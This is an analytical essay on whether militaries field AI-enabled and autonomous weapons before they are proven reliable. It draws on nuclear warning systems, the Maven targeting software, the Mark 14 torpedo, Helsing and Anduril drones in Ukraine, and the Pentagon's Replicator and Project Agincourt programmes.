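A false alarm from a nuclear warning system could lead to the destruction of the country that built it. No government can shift that harm onto others, so the demand for reliable machines should be strongest here. Much of the evidence fits this expectation. The Pentagon declared in 2022 that a person would stay involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that France, Britain and China have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, although rivals can't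 easily check such promises.

Horowitz thinks a nuclear state's caution depends on its confidence in its *second-strike capability*, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for example from submarines the enemy can't find. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system, but a state that fears losing its missiles and leaders in the first minutes may accept the risk.

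An automatic system for nuclear retaliation could lower the risk of nuclear war for an insecure state and raise it for a secure one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the leaders of an insecure state estimate a 1% chance each year of a surprise nuclear attack. They think the system would cut this to 0.2%, because the enemy could no longer hope to escape punishment. The system has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake. The total risk with the system would be 0.3% a year, less than a third of what it was. A secure state may face only a 0.01% chance of attack each year. Even if the system removed that danger completely, its 0.1% chance of starting a war by mistake would make nuclear war ten times as likely.

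The insecure state in this example builds the system even though it knows a failure would destroy it. So users who would suffer all the harm from a failure may still field a machine that sometimes fails, if they believe going without it is worse. The result also depends on numbers that nobody can check. By the formula for trials without a failure, the state would need 2,995 years without a mistaken launch to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one was no more than 0.1% a year.

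The Soviet Union's Cold War Perimeter system is the nearest thing to a real case, though analysts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff, the Soviet high command. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. This fits Horowitz's claim, since a state afraid of losing its leaders would want such a system. But on these accounts the Soviet Union did not hand the whole decision to a machine, since the launch still depended on people. The system may also have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a doubtful warning, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died.

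Poseidon is a harder case for Horowitz. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. In theory, it could wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz says that whether it exists and how close it is to deployment are disputed. Such a weapon gives up much of the control that he expects leaders to want, and he admits that Russia is a large exception. He explains it by Russia's sense that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. But that is a different kind of insecurity. Russia already has missile submarines and mobile launchers, so by his main measure it should be among the cautious states. If either kind of weakness counts, his claim becomes harder to prove wrong.

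Horowitz also suggests that automation might tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, but offers no evidence that either has adopted it. He says the coming years will answer the whole question.

A reliable system in one country could also lead another to field an unreliable one. If American drones and software could follow every mobile launcher in a rival's territory, the rival would lose confidence in its second strike and have more reason to automate. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would take so many sensors that better AI alone would not be enough. If he is wrong, careful testing on one side would not prevent the danger, because the better the tracking system worked, the more the rival would fear it.

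A treaty could require a person to approve every nuclear launch. Horowitz favours something like this but recognises that insecure states might refuse, because they have the most to gain from automatic launch.

### Leaders who take advice from software

Horowitz worries most about senior leaders who rely on AI advice without the procedures and training that restrain soldiers. Leaders also have trouble seeing when advice has failed. A soldier knows immediately when his rifle jams, but a general who picks one of three plans ranked by a program, and wins the battle with heavy losses, will never see how the other two would have gone. He may keep trusting a program that ranks plans badly, and other people will suffer for it.

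The spread of Maven suggests that known errors do little to hold back software of this kind. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times cited those figures in its report on Minab. Newer versions may be much better, and recognising objects is only one of Maven's jobs, but a gun that did so much worse than the one it replaced would be hard to sell. Software that advises people is easier to accept because its users expect someone to catch its mistakes. At Minab, however, some of the staff seem to have expected Maven to catch mistakes.

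Minab supports Horowitz's argument only in part. The harm did come through a dashboard rather than a runaway drone, but the people whom officials accused of trusting Maven too much were Central Command staff, who had procedures and presumably some training. Senior leaders contributed by demanding an overwhelming attack on a short timetable, which left the staff less time to question what was on the screen. Nobody has reported that the leaders did so on a program's advice. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine warns against relying on AI without human oversight, but it does not say how staff would get the time to provide that oversight.

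Nuclear decisions could combine both problems. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position, with more faith in his computer, might not question a false alarm. Presidents and ministers would be further from the sensors than any watch officer, with minutes to decide and perhaps a single recommendation to go on. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Horowitz notes that speed alone pushes people towards intuitive judgements. A president would probably have no accurate gauges to check the recommendation against, whereas the students in Skitka's simulator had them and still obeyed a faulty aid.

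Horowitz recommends the same training for senior policymakers as for warning crews, though it is harder to require a president to take a course than a commander's staff. He also thinks a program that recognised a real launch sooner could help by giving leaders more time to think, but only if they used the extra minutes to check its answer.

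## What combat does to weapons fielded before they are proven

Combat may still reveal that a weapon is bad after it has passed tests at home. Soldiers stop using a drone that keeps missing, and its maker has to improve it or lose the next order. If this happens quickly, fielding a half-tested weapon is a way of testing it, and the demand for reliability still has an effect, but a few months later. Parnas's Navy programmers relied on something like this, and the Pentagon now plans to choose its autonomous weapons partly on how they perform in combat.

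### From a miss to a repair

A failure in battle leads to a better weapon only if several people act on it. The operator has to notice the failure and decide that the weapon was at fault, rather than the weather or his own aim. He then has to tell somebody who can reach the engineers. The engineers must reproduce the fault, correct it and get a new version to the front. A unit that leaves a bad drone in its crates protects itself, but the engineers don't learn what went wrong.

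These steps take anywhere from minutes to months. A crew knows immediately when its drone crashes. Its complaint reaches the maker the same day if the two share a chat group, but much later if it has to pass through several headquarters and a ministry. Engineers can often change software within days, but a new motor or airframe takes longer because a factory has to make it.

Meanwhile, the enemy is also learning. In an invented example, a new version of a drone hits 60% of the time until the enemy learns to jam it two months later, and 15% after that. If a new version arrives every three months, the drone hits 45% of the time on average. The average falls to 30% if the army waits six months for each new version, and to 19% if it waits 21 months.

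Suppose that two more months of trials before each release would raise the starting hit rate from 60% to 75%. New versions would then arrive every five months instead of every three, and the average hit rate would fall to 39%. This army should skip the extra trials. But if the enemy needed longer than five months to respond, the tested drone would hit 75% of the time and the untested one 60%. The case for learning in combat is strongest where the enemy adapts fast and repairs are even faster. The case also depends on a drone that misses doing no other harm.

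### Twenty-one months to repair a torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that had three serious faults. The Navy corrected the last of them in September 1943, 21 months after the country entered the war. Clay Blair recounts this in *Silent Victory* (1975), his history of the submarine war against Japan.

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance developed the Mark 14 torpedo at Newport, Rhode Island, in the 1930s. The torpedo carried a secret device that was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and explode the warhead under the keel, where the blast does most damage. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, a firing pin would set it off. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the bureau did not want to blow them up. It had tested the magnetic device on a real target only in 1926, when it fired two shots at an old submarine and one exploded. When the bureau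 wanted another target, the Navy offered an old destroyer but forbade live warheads. Crews therefore practised with torpedoes that carried water instead of explosive, and recovered them afterwards.

Problems with the torpedoes appeared within weeks of Pearl Harbor. In December 1941 Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the submarine Sargo, fired 13 torpedoes in a series of attacks without result, then broke radio silence to question whether they worked. The bureau tended to blame the crews, and it had some reason to. Submariners often did miss, and through a periscope a torpedo that passes under a ship without exploding looks much like one that passes behind it.

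In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines based in Western Australia, had one of them fire torpedoes at a fishing net. One torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25, and on average the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep. American submarines had by then fired about 800 torpedoes at the enemy. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance disputed Lockwood's method, so he repeated the trial. The bureau accepted the finding in August, only after Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. The torpedoes ran deep because real warheads were heavier than the practice ones and because water flowing past the torpedo lowered the pressure at the depth gauge, which made it read too shallow. The instrument that the torpedo station at Newport used to check the depth had the same error, so the two readings agreed.

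Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded too early. The magnetic device had been adjusted for the earth's magnetic field near Newport, and the field is different in the tropics. A classifier trained on data from only one climate fails in others for much the same reason. Some captains disconnected the device without reporting it, which helped their crews but deprived the bureau of evidence. In June 1943, Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect it. Ralph Christie, an admiral in Australia who had helped develop the device, kept his submarines using it for about six more months.

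The remaining fault was in the torpedo's firing pin. In July 1943 Dan Daspit, captain of the submarine Tinosa, stopped a huge Japanese factory ship and moved to an ideal position 875 yards from its side. He fired nine torpedoes, and none exploded. He took his last one home for inspection. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had torpedoes fired at a cliff and dummy warheads dropped from a crane onto steel. Seven out of ten dummies that struck squarely failed because the impact jammed the pin. Glancing blows worked more often, so crews with better aim had been getting more duds. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, and submarines sailed with it that September.

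Horowitz's argument implies a faster repair. The crews suffered from the failures and noticed them quickly, and some risked their careers by complaining. But they could not refuse the torpedo, because there were too few others, and the office that could repair it did not believe them. Combat by itself did not reveal any of the three causes. After hundreds of shots at Japanese ships, people could still argue that the crews' aim was at fault, until trials with a net, a cliff and a crane settled the question. The Navy could have run all three trials before the war, but it was the failures in battle that gave Lockwood a reason to run them.

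### Helsing's drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone war has shortened several of these steps. Among the Western AI-enabled drones used there, Helsing's have the longest public record. Helsing was founded in Munich in 2021, and Germany buys its drones for Ukraine. It first supplied the HF-1, made with a Ukrainian manufacturer, and then its own HX-2, which weighs 12 kg and has a stated range of 100 km. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander says the HX-2's software can find targets by itself, but the pilot confirms the target before the drone flies on without him, so by that description it is not an autonomous weapon.

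Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the same unit, said that the HF-1 had poor results at first, that Helsing responded to complaints, and that the drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets in the Pokrovsk area. This is how defenders of the feedback loop say it works. Other units seem to have stopped taking part. About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage, according to a German defence ministry presentation of November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained and Kyiv Post summarised. Soldiers had called the drone expensive and ineffective, though the drones may have been in storage for other reasons.

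The HX-2 drone reportedly launched far less reliably at the front than in trials in Germany. In the German comparative trials it made 17 successful launches in a row, RBC-Ukraine reported, and a run of that length without a failure supports a launch reliability of at least 84%. In front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only 25% of the drones launched, according to the German presentation. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays the German newspaper's reporting. The article also cites a Ukrainian document that recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases and attributed most of the failures to unstable video, weak target acquisition and awkward touch controls rather than Russian defences.

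Sources also told Bloomberg that jamming cut the links between pilots and drones. According to the presentation, the drones lacked the software meant to help with this by guiding them in mid-flight and on the final approach and by recognising targets. If so, Helsing delivered the drones without its AI, and the front-line results are little evidence of whether that AI works.

Helsing rejected much of this. It denied that launches often failed. According to *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* (Chomsky), the company said more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone and the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. Helsing also cited hit rates at or near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The German ministry said its leaders had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

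In March 2026 DW watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to launch an HX-2. The motor failed to start, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It eventually took off, but the crew gave up because of cloud. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. The commander had a support chat with the maker, whose staff were due to visit. Karpyuk said he would go on using the drone.

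By July, Helsing's co-chief executive was saying about 70% of its drones in Ukraine had completed their missions, according to Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'*, citing The New York Times. A drone that hits 70% of the time would score 5 or fewer hits in only about one in 120 sets of 14 attempts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the two rates. The drones may have improved. The two figures may also measure different things, since the later one covers all of Helsing's drones and "completed" may include more than hits. At the reported price of €17,500 per drone, a hit costs about €49,000 at the first rate and €25,000 at the second. Germany, rather than the crew, pays for the drones.

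*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed industry source who said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 and that demand was growing where Starlink satellite links do not reach. But Helsing had told DW earlier that year that too few had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and had not answered a question about the hit rate. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* notes that independent sources can hardly check the newer claims. For comparison, it reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made loitering munition, in the three summer months of 2026.

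Ukraine's units, Germany's officials and Helsing have learned much about the HX-2 in a year, but an outsider still can't say how often it hits. The company's improvements seem to work outside Ukraine too. UNITED24 Media reported that 17 HX-2s made 15 successful attacks and two near misses in a US Army exercise in Lithuania in June 2026. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026) reports that strong jamming during the exercise stopped one American reconnaissance drone from working.

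### Anduril's drones and who pays for them

The American company Anduril had a similar start in Ukraine. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, it sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war, and Russian jamming defeated many of their flights. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misjudged the terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation. Anduril redesigned the drone and delivered the Ghost X to the front in December 2023. Its spokesperson said everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that the new model addressed the lessons learned earlier that year. By her account, the fix took less than a year, compared with 21 months for the torpedo.

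The company's Altius attack drone fared worse with at least one customer. Anduril sent about 100 to Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost connection and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

Orders for Altius drones then continued, though they should have stopped if war removed bad weapons. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more of the drones to Ukraine for use in the Black Sea. Taiwan received its first Altius drones that August. In November two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of up to $50 million.

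These buyers may have been right. Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied, and Anduril says the Altius has destroyed many valuable targets. Jamming may also be weaker over the sea than over the trenches. But when the security service gave up on the drone, the sales continued because others were paying for it.

In Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril says that "we do fail … a lot", on purpose, in thousands of tests a year. It says that jamming early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%, and that its engineers have worked beside Ukrainian units almost continuously since. It also quotes a saying that an 85% solution in soldiers' hands now is better than a perfect one that comes too late. Few soldiers would disagree if the solution really were 85%, but by the company's own account, many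 drones early in the war fell far short of that.

Madeline Hart, an author with ties to the software company Palantir, defended Anduril by arguing that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. She is right, and her point supports testing weapons before fielding them. The crashes in Florida destroyed two drones, but the same faults over Ukraine would have made a crew fail its mission and perhaps lose its position.

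Smaller firms have moved faster. KrattWorks, an Estonian maker of reconnaissance drones, has reached the third generation of its Ghost Dragon since 2022, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The company soon replaced the drone's original radio with one that hops between frequencies to find a clear one, and the drone can now navigate by landmarks. The KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research group, reports that Ukrainian firms also moved from commercial parts to their own communications, navigation and autonomy systems as jamming made the old equipment inadequate. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said that 96% of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, Reuters reported. Price and supply explain some of that share, as does making the drones in the country where they are used.

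Little of this experience concerns software that picks targets. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Most of the failures units reported involved catapults, motors, radios and satellite navigation, where crews could see the faults happen.

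### A Russian robot in Syria

Russia tested its Uran-9, a remotely operated armoured vehicle with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, in the war in Syria. In June 2018 a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, the control range was only 300 to 500 metres instead of several kilometres. The sights found targets at about 2 km, far short of what the designers had promised. The gun fired late several times and could not shoot accurately on the move. The researcher concluded that such robots would not be able to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

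As a trial this was a success, because using a few vehicles in a small war exposed faults that would not have shown on a parade ground. But evidence from combat holds back a weapon only if officials act on it, and within about a year Russia announced that the Uran-9 had entered service. Its makers said they had corrected the problems. In 2021 the defence minister announced a first unit with 20 of the vehicles. The makers may have solved in months what the researcher expected to take a decade, but they published no comparable trial to show it.

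### Replicator

Before Project Agincourt, the largest American attempt to field autonomous systems quickly was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. She wanted thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years, to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the programme to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy. After two years, press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds.

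The Pentagon kept much of its Replicator programme secret, so the programme's public record in trials consists of a few incidents and the makers' statements. The Pentagon chose Anduril's Ghost X drone for Replicator in 2024. In January 2025 a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor and says it fixed the fault before soldiers flew the drone again. An Army spokesman said the Ghost X performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold. Anduril also says that 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year, and that one brigade did 300% better against its mock opponents than units without it. That figure may show that the drone is worth having, but it doesn't measure how often the drone fails.

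Anduril also supplies Lattice, command software that the Pentagon chose as one way to coordinate Replicator's drones. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice went idle after they failed to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Several had to be towed back to shore, and Anduril says it later corrected the software. The boats were safe, in that they stopped when something was wrong, but they were not reliable, and in a battle their owner would have lost the use of a dozen boats for the day.

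The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, had a similar disappointment with a separate project for long-range attack drones. At a trial in Alaska, a drone made by AV repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming, according to ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*. Neither company at the trial did as well as the office had expected. The trial revealed problems that would have appeared in combat, before anyone's life depended on the drones.

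### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt, which is to turn the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts into an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, gives combat a formal role in deciding which weapons to buy. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October 2026, reported by MeriTalk, that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide "which systems scale, and which are cut". They said new systems would not be "declared ready on paper", because commanders had to be able to use them in combat.

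Hegseth has said the war in Ukraine shows that the military needs a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. His model, "warfighting acquisition", puts soldiers and engineers together and moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. The slowest step in fixing the torpedo was persuading a distant bureau that it was broken, which a unit that controlled the money would not have to do.

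There is a good case for treating combat as a form of testing. Front-line units found within a few weeks that the HX-2's launches failed, after tests on a range had shown no problem with them. In combat, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in mud and cold against countermeasures the enemy chooses, conditions that operational testing tries to imitate but rarely does. A war also provides far more launches than a test budget. West and Strasiser also put competitions and exercises before combat on their list, and they wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

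But the phrase "declared ready on paper" may mean that a system that has passed its paperwork must still prove itself with soldiers, which adds a test. Or it may mean that the paperwork matters less, and units would receive weapons first and learn about them afterwards. The letter does not say when operational testing will begin, but it calls operational units "our incubators", which suggests that they will receive unfinished weapons. Hegseth's wider reform of weapons buying puts schedule ahead of compliance and favours frequent deliveries of partly improved systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*.

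Who judges the evidence matters as much as where it comes from. According to the National Law Review, a joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. A command whose success depends on fielding robots quickly would be judging its own purchases, as the services did before Congress created the independent test office. The Bureau of Ordnance likewise judged complaints about its own torpedo.

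West and Strasiser are also working to a tight timetable. In the memo of 30 November, they promised to issue guidance to the services by 4 December, hold talks with Congress on buying powers by the end of the month and name a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", Vincent reported. None of the milestones she lists involves testing.

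### Armies at peace, and enemies who change

Most armed forces are not at war, so they have no combat evidence of their own, but they can use other countries' evidence to a limited extent. Germany is drawing on Ukraine's experience with the HX-2 drone. In November 2026 it also ran its own trials of the HX-2 and a rival drone from Stark, checking whether they could hit designated targets and whether their warheads worked. Both passed, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or hits. The drones had not yet completed qualification when the Army was planning first deliveries for the end of the year. It intends to equip its brigade in Lithuania with them in 2027.

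Ukraine treats the effectiveness of weapons as a state secret, so a foreign buyer may get a drone without learning how it performed in combat. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, but would not comment on how they performed. A manufacturer with engineers at the front knows more about how its weapons perform than any of its peacetime customers do, and has an obvious interest in choosing what to tell them.

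Evidence borrowed from another country's war may also not apply elsewhere. A drone's success against Russian jamming over the flat fields of Donbas is weak evidence that it could cope with Chinese jamming over the sea. West and Strasiser themselves say that commanders in Europe and the Pacific may need different mixtures of systems. Replicator was meant for a contest with China, so it could be fully tested in combat only in a war with China.

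The record from Ukraine is also incomplete. The published figures count launches and hits but not strikes on the wrong vehicle or on civilians, and a crew that has lost its video link may have no way of knowing what its drone hit. The commander quoted by DW said that the HX-2 can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. Units will eventually complain about that flaw because it wastes drones, but a tendency to confuse an ambulance with an army truck one time in 500 might never come up in the support chat.

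The enemy can also make a weapon's good record out of date overnight. Three hundred successful flights are evidence that a drone can withstand the jamming of those weeks, and when the Russians change frequency the count has to start again. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in September 2026 that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before the army has finished buying it. The military analyst Ryan opens *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* with this remark, and argues that armed forces at peace have seldom matched the speed of those at war. Some of that slowness is waste, but Ukraine replaces its drones quickly because the old ones have stopped working while soldiers were using them.
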